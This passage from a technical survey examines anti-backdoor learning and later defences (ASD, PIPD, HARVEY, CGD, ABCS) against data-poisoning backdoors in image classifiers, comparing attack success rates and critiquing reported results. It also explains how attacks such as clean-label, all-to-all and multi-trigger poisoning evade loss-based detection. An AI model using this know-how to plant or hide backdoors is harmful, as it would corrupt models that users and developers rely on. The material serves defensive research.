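Ordinary training slows down by itself because the push, 1 − *p*, approaches zero as *p*, the probability of the given label, approaches 1. Gradient ascent drives *p* towards zero instead, so the push grows towards 1 and stays there. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Shift the Trigger*, note that gradient ascent therefore has no natural stopping point and that the loss on poisoned examples can grow without bound.

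This makes it easy to change the model too much. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) tested gradient ascent on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Gradient ascent removed the backdoor at first, but further training could change the model in arbitrary directions. When the researchers had to use a reconstructed trigger instead of the true one, gradient ascent often removed the backdoor but substantially reduced clean accuracy. ABL limits this damage with a small learning rate and a fixed number of epochs, although neither depends on whether the backdoor is gone.

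Gradient ascent also doesn't specify which class will replace the target label. It lowers the target's logit and raises every other class's logit in proportion to that class's current probability. For a triggered picture of a cat, the most probable alternative may well be "cat", and the model would then return to the correct answer. But the same wrong class might gain in many triggered pictures, so that the trigger makes the model predict a new wrong label. Zhao and colleagues call this trigger shifting.

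The risk is easiest to see with two classes, where lowering the probability of one raises the other. Suppose a model has learned to label any film review containing "cf" as positive. Gradient ascent on the poisoned reviews could teach it that "cf" means negative. The ASR would fall to zero, but positive reviews containing "cf" would now get the wrong label, and the ASR does not count those. Zhao and colleagues therefore add the trigger to test texts from every class and measure how many the model classifies correctly. Li and colleagues did not test the two-class case, since their datasets had 10, 12 and 43 classes. Even with more classes, a low ASR does not rule out that the model now links the trigger to another class.

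### What ABL takes for granted

ABL works only if the model learns the trigger sooner than most of the clean data. Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't easily avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn makes the attack weak or requires more poisoned examples. Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, call this requirement the early-backdoor-learning assumption. They say it typically holds for large triggers and high poisoning rates but is unreliable for weaker backdoors.

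The unlearning step also assumes a single target label. If an attacker used two triggers with different target labels, the isolated images might all contain the trigger that the model learned faster, and forgetting it would not necessarily affect the other. The argument about a shared link also fails if the attacker changes each poisoned image's label to the next class, because the trigger is then not tied to a single label.

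ABL also needs enough poisoned images to fill the isolated set. With 50,000 images and an isolation rate of 1%, it isolates 500. If the poisoning rate is 0.5%, only 250 images are poisoned, so at least half of the isolated images are clean, and GGA raises the loss on their correct labels. If the dataset has no poison, all 500 are clean. A lower isolation rate would reduce this harm but leave fewer poisoned images to unlearn from, and the defender does not know the poisoning rate. Clean-label attacks cause a similar problem even when isolation is perfect, because the model could forget part of the target class along with the trigger.

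The defender must control the training but doesn't need any clean data. An attacker who controls only the data could still try to keep the loss on poisoned examples high. Li and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody yet knew how to do this without interfering in the training. Guo and colleagues have since found that an attacker can do it by adding some images that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels.

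## How well did ABL work in its authors' experiments?

Li and colleagues tested ABL on images against ten attacks, all of which predate it, so none of the attackers tried to keep the loss on poisoned images high. Six are BadNets, Trojan, Blend, Dynamic, SIG and CL. The other four work through the network's internal features. FC and LBA use optimisation to choose their changes to the images, DFST gives the image a particular visual style, and CBA uses a combination of ordinary image features as its trigger.

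The authors tested ABL on three datasets. CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, which has about 39,000 pictures of German traffic signs in 43 classes, both contain 32 × 32 pixel images, and the authors used a small 16-layer network to classify them. The third dataset was a 12-class subset of ImageNet with about 12,400 larger photographs, for which they used a 34-layer network. They ran all ten attacks on CIFAR-10, five on GTSRB and four on the ImageNet subset, partly because they could not reproduce some attacks on the other two datasets.

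The listed poisoning rate is 10% for every attack. For the clean-label attacks SIG and CL, this may mean 10% of the target class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so poisoning 10% of the whole dataset would put the trigger on every image in the target class.

The three rival defences all repair a finished model with the help of some clean data:

- Fine-pruning removes neurons that are rarely active on clean images.
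- Mode connectivity repair (MCR) trains a continuous path of models that starts at the backdoored one, and picks a model from along the path.
- Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data, then uses that copy as a teacher for the backdoored model. It had 5% of the clean training data.

ABL used no clean data but required control of the training, so it suits different users from the other three methods. The ranking is irrelevant to many of those users.

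### The main results

On CIFAR-10, ABL reduced the average ASR from 97.7% without a defence to 7.7%. The table gives the results for ABL and its two closest rivals.

| Attack | ASR, MCR | ASR, NAD | ASR, ABL | Clean accuracy, ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.3% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 86.1% |
| Trojan | 23.9% | 18.2% | 3.8% | 87.5% |
| Blend | 31.9% | 4.6% | 16.2% | 84.1% |
| Dynamic | 26.9% | 22.5% | 18.5% | 85.3% |
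| SIG | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 88.3% |
| CL | 19.9% | 16.1% | 0.0% | 89.0% |
| FC | 44.4% | 58.7% | 0.1% | 82.4% |
| DFST | 39.2% | 35.2% | 5.3% | 79.8% |
| LBA | 15.5% | 10.2% | 0.1% | 80.5% |
| CBA | 38.8% | 33.1% | 29.8% | 84.7% |
| Average | 24.4% | 20.4% | 7.7% | 84.8% |

NAD's average clean accuracy was 80.4%, so ABL did better on both measures. About 70% of ABL's lead in ASR comes from two attacks, FC and DFST. On the other eight attacks, the average ASR was 8.9% for ABL and 13.8% for NAD.

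ABL's lead over NAD on GTSRB depends on a single attack, Dynamic. ABL cut its ASR to 6.2%, while NAD left it at 68.7%. On the other four attacks NAD did better, with an average ASR of 3.3% against 7.5% for ABL. (The paper gives NAD's average over all five as 19.2%, but the individual results average 16.4%.) On the ImageNet subset, the average ASR was 6.0% with ABL, 13.4% with NAD and 19.9% with MCR.

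NAD was clearly better than ABL against Blend, although Li and colleagues call ABL the most effective defence against all ten attacks in their conference slides. The results are averages over several runs, but the paper gives no error bars, so the small differences on BadNets don't establish a ranking. The gap of almost 59 points on FC is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Fine-pruning hardly worked. On CIFAR-10, the average ASR was still 75%, and the ASR for BadNets was 99.98%. The test may not have been fair, though. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* reports 5.6% for fine-pruning against BadNets with the same dataset and network, and *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) reports 1.8% with a larger network.

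### Blend, Dynamic and CBA

Three attacks account for more than four-fifths of ABL's remaining ASR on CIFAR-10. Against the other seven, the average was only 1.8%.

Blend was a problem on every dataset, with an ASR of 16% on CIFAR-10, 25% on GTSRB and 21% on the ImageNet subset. Li and colleagues suspect that Blend and SIG are hard to isolate and unlearn because their triggers merge with the background and resemble patterns that also occur in clean pictures, a limitation they leave to future work. The explanation doesn't fit SIG very well, since ABL reduced its ASR to 0.1% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on the ImageNet subset. The default settings may be part of the problem with Blend. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* tuned ABL separately for each attack and reduced Blend's ASR to 1.6%, although a real defender would not know which attack to tune for.

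Of the ten attacks, only Dynamic and CBA use triggers that vary from image to image. ABL relies on poisoned images resembling each other, so it should work less well against varying triggers. But this can't be the whole explanation either, because ABL worked much better against Dynamic on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10.

### Clean accuracy

On CIFAR-10, models trained with ABL had an average clean accuracy of 84.8%, slightly higher than the 83.6% of the backdoored models without a defence. This is probably because only the defended models were trained with data augmentation.

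ABL performed somewhat worse than training on purely clean data, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that the two are on a par. Without poison or a defence, the same network reached 89.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 4.4 points above ABL's average when the training data was poisoned. The gap was 2.6 points on GTSRB and 3.1 on the ImageNet subset.

ABL can also lower a model's accuracy when the training data contains no poison, which matters to a defender who doesn't know whether a dataset is poisoned. Li and colleagues measured small drops in this case, from 89.1% to 88.4% on CIFAR-10, 97.9% to 96.4% on GTSRB and 89.9% to 88.3% on the ImageNet subset. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* reports a much larger drop on CIFAR-10, from 91% to 70%, so a user can't count on the drop being small.

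Clean accuracy also depends on the details of training. In the log that Li and colleagues published with their code, a BadNets model ends with a clean accuracy of 91.8% and an ASR of 0.16%, compared with 86.1% and 3.0% in the paper.

### How well the first stage finds poison

Li and colleagues measured what local gradient ascent (LGA) contributes by training with and without it for 20 epochs, then isolating the 1% of images with the lowest loss. The table gives the isolation precision, which is the share of those images that were poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 10%, picking images at random would give a precision of about 10%.

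| Dataset | Without LGA | With LGA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 89% | 100% |
| ImageNet subset | 21% | 100% |

With LGA, precision was 100% at all three loss thresholds tested, so the choice of threshold seems to matter little for this attack. On GTSRB, ranking the images by loss alone worked nearly as well, possibly because training there used a tenth of the learning rate, so the model may not yet have fitted many of the clean signs after 20 epochs.

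These figures are for BadNets only. Li and colleagues also compared ABL with Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, two established methods that use a trained model's internal features to find poisoned examples, on six classic CIFAR-10 attacks, including BadNets. Both methods did well on BadNets and Trojan but poorly on Blend, Dynamic, SIG and CL, whose triggers affect the whole image. ABL had the highest precision on all six attacks.

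They also tried to isolate images by the model's confidence after training with label smoothing, which lowers each label's target probability from 100%. This worked much less well against the Trojan, Blend and Dynamic attacks, probably because the model was similarly confident about clean and poisoned images.

The best time to isolate images depends on the attack. For BadNets, isolating them after 10 epochs gave an ASR of 1.1%, compared with 3.0% after 20 and 4.1% after 40. For Dynamic, the ASR was 25.3% after 10 epochs and 18.5% after 20. The model may need longer to learn a trigger that keeps changing, so an early ranking may miss more of the poisoned images. The default of 20 epochs is a compromise for a defender who doesn't know the attack.

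### More poison, less poison and a larger isolated set

Li and colleagues kept the isolation rate at 1% and varied the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10. The table shows the ASR after ABL.

| Attack | 1% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 50% poisoned | 70% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Trojan | 3.2% | 3.8% | 16.1% | 29.3% |
| Blend | 8.6% | 16.2% | 27.3% | 62.3% |
| Dynamic | 13.4% | 18.5% | 25.7% | 69.4% |

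The results at a 1% poisoning rate are encouraging. The dataset then contains only 500 poisoned images and ABL isolates 500 images, so for every poisoned image it misses, it isolates a clean one. Even so, the ASR was no higher than at a 10% poisoning rate, and clean accuracy stayed between 84% and 89%. The ASR of SIG and CL fell to almost zero, though both attacks were already weak at the 1% rate.

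When 50% of the training images were poisoned, the 500 images ABL isolated were only 2% of the poisoned ones, yet ABL still removed most of the backdoor. The defended models had a clean accuracy of only 61% to 71%, but this was mostly due to the data, since the undefended models reached only 66% to 75%. When 70% were poisoned, ABL failed against Blend and Dynamic. Li and colleagues point out that nobody should train a model on such a dataset. The test is still useful because it shows that a small sample of poisoned images can be enough to remove most of a backdoor, at least when the trigger is a simple patch.

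They also raised the isolation rate from 1% to as much as 20%, with the usual 10% of the data poisoned. A larger isolated set lowered the ASR further but reduced clean accuracy, partly because the isolated set can be larger than the poisoned set. At an isolation rate of 20%, ABL isolates 10,000 images, but only 5,000 are poisoned, so at least half of the images the model unlearns are clean. Isolation rates below 5% worked reasonably well against all six classic attacks.

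### Isolation and unlearning compared

ABL could work because it finds poisoned images well or because it makes good use of the ones it finds. Li and colleagues tested this on BadNets by keeping ABL's isolation step and replacing its unlearning step with ten alternatives, once with 20% of the data isolated and once with 1%.

Some alternatives change the isolated images, for example by adding noise to the pixels or shuffling the labels. "Self-learning" trains a new model on the remaining images and uses it to relabel the isolated ones. Others discard the isolated images and either fine-tune the backdoored model on the rest or train a new model from scratch. The table shows the ASR for seven of the ten alternatives and for ABL.

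| What replaces the unlearning step | ASR, 20% isolated | ASR, 1% isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the pixels | 57.5% | 100% |
| Shuffled labels | 30.2% | 99.98% |
| Self-learning | 21.3% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning all layers on the rest | 99.1% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer on the rest | 22.3% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning a model pretrained on ImageNet | 12.2% | 100% |
| Retraining from scratch on the rest | 11.2% | 100% |
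| Nothing (ABL's own unlearning) | 3.0% | 3.0% |

Isolating 20% of the training data was almost enough by itself to remove the backdoor. Retraining from scratch on the remaining data cut the ASR to 11.2% and kept clean accuracy at 86.0%. In the tests at lower poisoning rates, 500 BadNets images were enough for an ASR of 99.5%, so the remaining data must have contained far fewer than 500 of the 5,000 poisoned images. ABL's ranking by loss must therefore have caught well over 90% of them, though it also discarded at least 5,000 clean images.

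When only 1% of the training data was isolated, most of the poisoned images stayed in the training set, and every alternative to ABL's gradient ascent left the ASR at 99.9% or higher. Only gradient ascent could remove the backdoor using so small a sample. This is the best evidence that the unlearning step does something ordinary filtering can't. Li and colleagues note that another detection method could replace LGA, as long as it supplies a small and fairly pure set of poisoned images.

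ABL's results in the comparison at 20% isolation are less reliable. Its ASR and clean accuracy, 3.04% and 86.11%, are identical to its results at 1%, even though isolating so many clean images should have lowered the accuracy. The authors probably used the 1% result in both comparisons. If so, they did not show that ABL beats retraining when the isolated set is large.

### The cost in time

On the ImageNet subset, isolation took about 140 seconds, less than 3% of an 80-minute standard training run. Unlearning takes even less time. In a rerun on CIFAR-10, *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* measured 740 seconds for ABL's first stage, 2,450 for the ordinary training that followed and 10 for unlearning. The total of 3,200 seconds was about a third of the time needed by the paper's own defence and a fourteenth of that needed by DBD, another defence that acts during training.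 These figures exclude any search for good settings, which would require several full runs.

### Unlearning reconstructed triggers

Li and colleagues combined the unlearning step with Neural Cleanse to repair finished models, and the combination worked on attacks besides BadNets. The ASR fell from 100% to 1.2% for Blend and to 3.2% for SIG, while clean accuracy fell by 1.4 and 3.6 points respectively. The reported figures for Trojan, an ASR of 5.33% and a clean accuracy of 79.78%, are identical to those for DFST in the main results, which may be a copying error.

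The Blend result shows that gradient ascent can remove a Blend backdoor when it has suitable examples, yet the full method left an ASR of 16% on the same attack. ABL's weakness is therefore more likely to be the images it isolates than the unlearning itself. However, the two experiments also differ in other ways, since the repair had clean images and started from a differently trained model.

### When the attack success rate is too low

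Some of ABL's best results may reflect overcorrection. A model with no backdoor and 88% clean accuracy misclassifies 12% of the test images. If its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes of CIFAR-10, about 1.3% of the images get any particular wrong label, so a trigger with no effect should produce an ASR of roughly 1%. ABL's ASR was below that, at 0.09% for SIG and zero for CL, and the published BadNets log ends at 0.16%.

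In these cases the trigger probably still influences the model, but now makes it less likely to predict the target label. The ASR doesn't count the resulting errors, or those caused by the trigger shifting that Zhao and colleagues found with plain gradient ascent.

Li and colleagues did not report the accuracy on triggered images, which would reveal both. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* gives an example of how much this accuracy can show beyond the ASR. It compares two methods of removing a syntax trigger from a language model that classifies film reviews. The first left an ASR of 6% and the second 20%, but the model classified only 67% of triggered reviews correctly after the first, compared with 79% after the second. A model retrained on clean data also scored 79%. The 67% is an average over three runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

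## When are poisoned examples not learned first, and what have later methods changed?

ABL can isolate the right examples only if the loss on poisoned examples falls before the loss on most clean ones. Wu and colleagues tested this independently in BackdoorBench, which contains 20 attacks and 32 defences. Their main comparison covers 11,492 combinations of 12 attacks, 16 defences, four datasets, four kinds of network and five poisoning rates (0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%).

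### Fast learning and its exceptions

Wu and colleagues tracked the training loss on CIFAR-10 for BadNets, Blend and SIG. In most cases the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. The difference grew with the poisoning rate and with the strength of the trigger, which for Blend meant a less transparent picture. They also counted how often the model gave an image its training label in one epoch and a different label in the next. With a high enough poisoning rate and a strong trigger, this happened less often to poisoned images than to clean ones.

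BadNets was the exception, because the loss on its poisoned images sometimes fell more slowly than the loss on clean images, even though the trained model had a high ASR. Wu and colleagues think the patch was too small to survive data augmentation. ABL doesn't use augmentation until it has isolated the suspected examples, so it may not have this problem. Anyone adding ABL to an existing training program would have to turn augmentation off for the first stage.

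A clean-label attack, CL, caused a more serious failure. When Wu and colleagues ran ABL against CL on CIFAR-10, all 500 isolated images were poisoned at a poisoning rate of 10%, but none were at 5%. Picking 500 images at random would have caught about 25 poisoned ones, so the ranking did worse than chance. CL distorts the images it poisons to make the object harder to recognise, so the model probably found the easiest clean images easier to learn than the poisoned ones.

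The perfect result at 10% may also be less impressive than it looks. If the rate refers to the whole dataset, every image in the target class carried the trigger, so ABL only had to pick images from that class.

### Too little poison to fill the isolated set

At low poisoning rates, even a perfect ranking isn't enough. ABL isolates a fixed share *q* of the training data, and if the poisoning rate *ρ* is lower than *q*, clean images must fill the remaining places:

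isolation precision ≤ min(1, *ρ*/*q*)

The table applies this limit to 50,000 images and the default isolation rate of 1%, or 500 images.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | Highest possible precision | Fewest clean images isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 10% | 450 |
| 0.5% | 250 | 50% | 250 |
| 1% | 500 | 100% | 0 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 100% | 0 |

At a rate of 0.1%, GGA therefore raises the loss on at least 450 clean images with correct labels. It could still remove the backdoor. Suppose the ranking catches 25 of the 50 poisoned images. GGA gives each isolated image 99 times the weight of any other image, so those 25 weaken the trigger 99 times as strongly as the other 25 reinforce it. But clean accuracy falls, and the drop could be concentrated in one or two classes, because the clean images with the lowest loss are likely to come from the classes that are easiest to learn.

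The ranking itself also gets worse when few examples are poisoned. Wu and colleagues found that at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, poisoned images still produced large and similar gradients, but there were too few of them to dominate training. With batches of 64 images, only about one batch in 16 would contain a poisoned image.

### Newer attacks and larger networks

In *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested ABL on CIFAR-10 against eleven attacks, using BackdoorBench's code where it was available. Poisoned images made up 5% of the data. ABL cut the ASR to 5.2% or less for BadNets, Blend, SIG, CL and two others, but left it above 80% for WaNet, Dynamic, BPP, FLIP and GCB.

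FLIP and GCB are clean-image attacks, in which the attacker changes the training labels but not the images. Without an added pattern, the model has no easy shortcut to learn, and the loss on the poisoned examples stays high. With ABL as the defense, the attack success rate was 99.6% for FLIP and 100% for GCB.

In WaNet and Dynamic, the attacker adds not only poisoned images but also correctly labeled images with a distortion similar to the trigger. The model then has to learn the exact trigger instead of treating any distortion as a sign of the target label, which probably takes longer.

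Results for ABL on the same attack differ widely between papers. The next table compares Xu and colleagues' figures with three other tests on CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* and the 2025 paper by Zhao and Wressnegger tuned ABL for each attack. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) kept the loss threshold at 0.5 and averaged five runs. All four tests used 18-layer networks.

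| Attack | Adaptive splitting paper, tuned | 2025 paper, tuned | Xu and colleagues | 2026 paper, fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.1% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Blend | 1.6% | 6.6% | 4.4% | 35.0% |
| CL | 1.3% | 0.8% | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| Dynamic | 5.1% | 6.3% | 83.0% | 3.1% |
| WaNet | 2.2% | 55.8% | 81.2% | 60.0% |

Part of the disagreement is due to chance. In the 2026 paper, the standard deviation over five runs was 38 points for Blend and 49 for WaNet. With a spread that wide, ABL must have worked almost completely in some runs and hardly at all in others, so a single run is weak evidence of how well it defends against these attacks.

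The size of the network also matters. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) tested ABL on a small 16-layer network like the one Li and colleagues used and on the larger 18-layer one. On traffic signs, the average ASR over six attacks was 7.8% with the small network and 34.8% with the large one. WaNet's ASR rose from 5.6% to 99.9%. This is probably because the larger network learns clean traffic signs almost as quickly as the trigger, which leaves little difference in loss for ABL to use.

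### What ABL costs in clean accuracy

In all four tests, ABL's average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 88%, some four to six points below the undefended models. The loss was larger on harder tasks. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) report an average of 41% with ABL and 61% without a defence. When the training data contained no poison, ABL lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 83.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.2% to 37.5% on Tiny-ImageNet.

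The loss can disappear in a combined score. BackdoorBench and several later papers use the defence effectiveness rate:

DER = (fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

If ASR or clean accuracy rises, DER counts the fall as zero. For BadNets on Tiny-ImageNet, ABL reduced ASR to zero and clean accuracy from 61.8% to 47.1%. ABL's DER was 92.7%, even though the model lost almost a quarter of its clean accuracy.

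The accuracy figures also cast doubt on ABL's low ASR for CL. A CIFAR-10 model that never predicted the target label would have an ASR of zero and lose about nine points of clean accuracy, since one test image in ten belongs to that class. With ABL, clean accuracy fell by 8.7 points in the 2026 paper and 11.3 points in Xu and colleagues' test. ABL may therefore have made the model forget much of the target class as well as the trigger. This would also explain how the ASR could fall at a poisoning rate where Wu and colleagues found no poisoned images in the isolated set. Accuracy by class would show whether this happened, but neither paper reports it for ABL.

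### How much do the settings matter?

Wu and colleagues found that changing ABL's main setting had little effect on its ASR or clean accuracy, but other researchers describe ABL as sensitive to its settings. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) write that the best loss threshold depends on the attack, because models learn different triggers at different speeds. A threshold that is too low may not suppress the backdoor, while one that is too high may keep the model from learning clean images. The two researchers tried six thresholds between 0 and 0.5 for every attack and reported the best result.

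These findings don't necessarily conflict. Wu and colleagues tested sensitivity only on BadNets and Blend at a poisoning rate of 5%, where the loss on poisoned images usually falls early and a range of thresholds should work. Tuning is also not enough to stop harder attacks. WaNet still had an ASR of 55.8% on the larger network with the best of six thresholds.

Unlearning too strongly can also reduce clean accuracy. Zhao and Wressnegger's 2025 defence, HARVEY, also uses gradient ascent, with a weight of 0.01. When they raised the weight to 0.015 or more, either clean accuracy fell or the defence separated poisoned from clean images less well. The damage also depends on what the isolated set contains. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* reports that ABL also isolated some clean images for WaNet and for Refool, an attack that uses reflections as triggers. Unlearning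 the isolated images left clean accuracy at 84.1% for WaNet and 82.7% for Refool, compared with about 94% without a defence.

### Several target labels

Most tests use one target label. In an all-to-all attack, the attacker changes each poisoned image's label to the next class, so a cat image with the trigger is labelled "deer". If the poisoned images are spread evenly over ten classes, the best a model can do using only the trigger is to give each label a probability of 10%, for a loss of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. To reduce that loss, it must also recognise the object, which it also has to learn to do from the clean images.

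Even two target labels could be enough to disrupt ABL. Suppose an attacker uses one trigger, and the object in the picture determines which of two labels the image gets. If the two labels are equally common, the lowest loss the model can reach from the trigger alone is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is above LGA's default threshold of 0.5.

An attacker could also use a separate trigger for each label. With ten triggers and 5,000 poisoned images, each trigger would appear in 500 images. One trigger's images would be enough to fill ABL's isolated set, leaving the other nine triggers untouched.

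The evidence on defences against such attacks is thin. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) tested their method, ABCS, on an all-to-all version of Blend and measured an ASR of 1.9% with a clean accuracy of 94.0%. This suggests that the model still became confident about triggered images sooner than about many clean ones, perhaps because it had learned the objects by then. The result doesn't show that ABL would succeed, since ABCS selects images differently.

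### Adaptive splitting: building up a clean set

ABL selects suspected poisoned examples only once. ASD, the defence in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, keeps updating a clean pool and a polluted pool throughout training. The model learns from both images and labels in the clean pool but only from images in the polluted pool, a technique called semi-supervised learning.

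ASD's clean pool starts with ten trusted images per class. Because the model has not learned from the attacker's labels, a mislabelled poisoned image has a high loss. Low loss therefore indicates a clean image in ASD, whereas in ABL it indicates a poisoned one. Training on CIFAR-10 proceeds as follows.

1. Until epoch 60, ASD fills the clean pool with the lowest-loss images of each class and gradually enlarges it.
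2. Until epoch 90, it takes the lowest-loss images of the whole dataset, regardless of class. This avoids having to fill a quota from the target class, where the poisoned images are.
3. Until epoch 120, it also looks for clean images that the model finds hard. A temporary copy of the model trains on the whole dataset for one epoch, with all the labels. ASD adds the images whose loss fell least to the clean pool and discards the copy.

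The last step is needed because hard clean images and poisoned images both have a high loss at that point. Like ABL, it relies on the model learning poisoned images faster, so one epoch of ordinary training lowers the loss on poisoned images much more than on hard clean ones.

In the paper's own tests on CIFAR-10, ASD had an average ASR of 1.1% and a clean accuracy of 93.3%, compared with 2.1% and 88.7% for a tuned ABL. ASD thus improved mainly on accuracy. On traffic signs, their clean accuracies were close, at 97.0% for ASD and 95.9% for ABL.

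ASD depends on the poisoned images having wrong labels. In a clean-label attack their labels are correct, so they can have a low loss and enter the clean pool. Xu and colleagues measured ASRs of 99.5% and 89.3% for the clean-label attacks SIG and CTRL after ASD. With ABL instead, the ASRs were 0.4% and 2.4%. ASD also needs trusted images, though only 100 for all of CIFAR-10, while ABL needs none.

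### Progressive isolation: correcting the first choice

*Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (2023) gives two reasons why a single ranking by loss is unreliable. Some poisoned images still have a high loss when the defender ranks them, and classes differ in their average loss. A clean image from an easy class can therefore have a lower loss than a poisoned image, even if its loss is typical for that class.

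The paper's method, PIPD, makes a preliminary split of the training images and then repeats the isolation several times, using each split to produce the next. The model then trains normally on the images PIPD considers clean. For the suspected images, PIPD uses a selective training step designed to keep the model from learning the backdoor.

In Xu and colleagues' test, PIPD had an average ASR of 20.3% over the eleven attacks, compared with 43.7% for ABL, and raised average clean accuracy from 87.5% to 92.1%. Against BPP, where ABL had failed completely, it reduced ASR from 99.2% to 0.9%. But the clean-image attacks FLIP and GCB still had ASRs of 66.9% and 87.7%. Later rounds can correct individual errors in the preliminary split, but they have few correctly identified poisoned images to work from if most were initially placed with the clean ones.

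### HARVEY: learning the backdoor on purpose

HARVEY uses repeated splitting in the opposite direction from ASD. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) argue that a model that has learned little except the backdoor is easier to train than one that has learned only the clean task. They use such a model to identify the poisoned examples, then discard the model.

1. A model trains normally for 20 epochs, and HARVEY takes the half of the dataset with the lowest loss. This half contains a larger share of poison than the whole.
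2. A new model trains on that half for ten epochs, then uses gradient ascent for one epoch to forget the images in the other half.
3. HARVEY uses the new model to split the whole dataset again. The lowest-loss half of the suspected images becomes the next training set, with a few images added so that no class disappears. HARVEY repeats this and the previous step for 20 rounds.
4. By then the model associates the whole target class with the backdoor, so clean images of that class are among the suspects. HARVEY recovers many of them with the model from the first round, which still distinguishes the two.
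5. A fresh model trains on all the images that HARVEY considers clean.

HARVEY trains for ten epochs using ABL's LGA, but lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01. A loss of 0.01 corresponds to a probability of 99% for the labeled class, so the model can learn the poisoned images thoroughly. HARVEY also reverses ABL's use of gradient ascent, removing what the model learned about clean images to make the backdoor stand out.

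HARVEY splits the data using the reverse cross-entropy loss, *C*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the given label and *C* is a constant. The cut-off is half the maximum loss, so HARVEY treats an image as suspicious if *p* is above 50%. Zhao and Wressnegger found that ordinary cross-entropy worked less well and lowered clean accuracy for WaNet from 93.6% to 84.1%. The cut-off probably explains this. Both losses fall as *p* rises, so they rank images identically, but the cut-off of 5.0 used for ordinary cross-entropy corresponds to a *p* of only 0.7%. Many clean images would have exceeded that and counted as poison.

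On CIFAR-10 with the larger network, HARVEY had an average ASR of 0.9% over six attacks. Its clean accuracy was 93.6%, almost the same as without a defence. It caught 99.7% of the poisoned images. About a third of the images it discarded were clean, but losing them evidently did little harm. The whole procedure took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.56 for ABL and 0.52 for ordinary training.

HARVEY still requires the lowest-loss half of the data to contain a higher share of poisoned examples than the rest. This condition is weaker than ABL's, which concerns the lowest-loss 1%, but some attacks violate it. When Zhao and Wressnegger retested HARVEY in 2026, the ASR on CIFAR-10 after the defense was 39.6% for LF, which uses a trigger made of low-frequency patterns, and 75.4% for Adaptive Blend, which puts only random pieces of the trigger into each training image. On traffic signs, the ASR exceeded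 96% for both attacks.

### CGD: checking the labels with CLIP

All the methods so far judge the training data with models trained on that same data. Xu and colleagues add a public version of CLIP, the model that matches images with text and can classify images without further training. Their defence, CGD, calculates two scores for each training image:

- CLIP's loss on the given label, which is high if the label doesn't match the picture
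- the loss of the suspicious model after five epochs of ordinary training, which is low if the model has learned the image unusually early

CGD treats an image as triggered if it is in the top 10% by CLIP's loss or the bottom 10% by the model's. The CGD paper calls both scores entropy, but each is the cross-entropy loss on one label, as in ABL, and not the spread of the prediction, which STRIP measures. CLIP's loss detects mislabelled poison, including clean-image attacks that ABL misses. The model's loss is ABL's own criterion, which CGD uses mainly to catch clean-label attacks.

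This marks between 5,000 and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images as triggered, although only 2,500 were poisoned in the tests, so at least half of the marked images are clean. To limit the damage, CGD trains the model normally on the images that look clean on both scores, and on the suspicious ones it trains the model to unlearn the given labels and imitate CLIP's predictions. Those predictions provide replacement labels, which gradient ascent alone does not, and this should make trigger shifting less likely.

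The combination was necessary. In one comparison, the average ASR was 94% with unlearning alone, 54% with unlearning and normal training, and 0.1% with all three components. Over the eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, CGD averaged an ASR of 0.2% and a clean accuracy of 93.2%. It added less than three minutes to ordinary training.

CGD relies on CLIP's ability to classify the images. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, CLIP was right only 13.4% of the time, barely better than guessing among ten digits, and BPP's ASR stayed at 100%. Xu and colleagues also weakened CLIP with random noise, and CGD still worked when CLIP's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet was 7.5%. But a random guess there is right only 0.5% of the time, so CLIP still provided a good deal of information.

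CLIP might itself contain a backdoor. Xu and colleagues tested this with a BadNets trigger, including the case where CLIP and the poisoned data had the same trigger and target label. The ASR never exceeded 0.6%, because the suspicious model's loss still identified the poisoned images. A trigger that also evaded detection by this loss would be a harder test.

### ABCS: adding up entropy over training

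Zhao and Wressnegger's 2026 method, ABCS, selects a coreset instead of trying to sort every image. A coreset is a smaller set of images informative enough to replace the full dataset, and ABCS trains a new model on it. Poisoned images are poor candidates for the coreset because a model soon has nothing left to learn from them.

ABCS measures how informative an image is by the entropy of the model's prediction. STRIP perturbs a test input before it measures entropy, whereas ABCS uses the training images as they are. It rescales the entropies to between 0 and 1 in each epoch and averages them over 40 epochs:

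CENT(*x*) = (1/*T*) Σ *Hₜ*(*x*)

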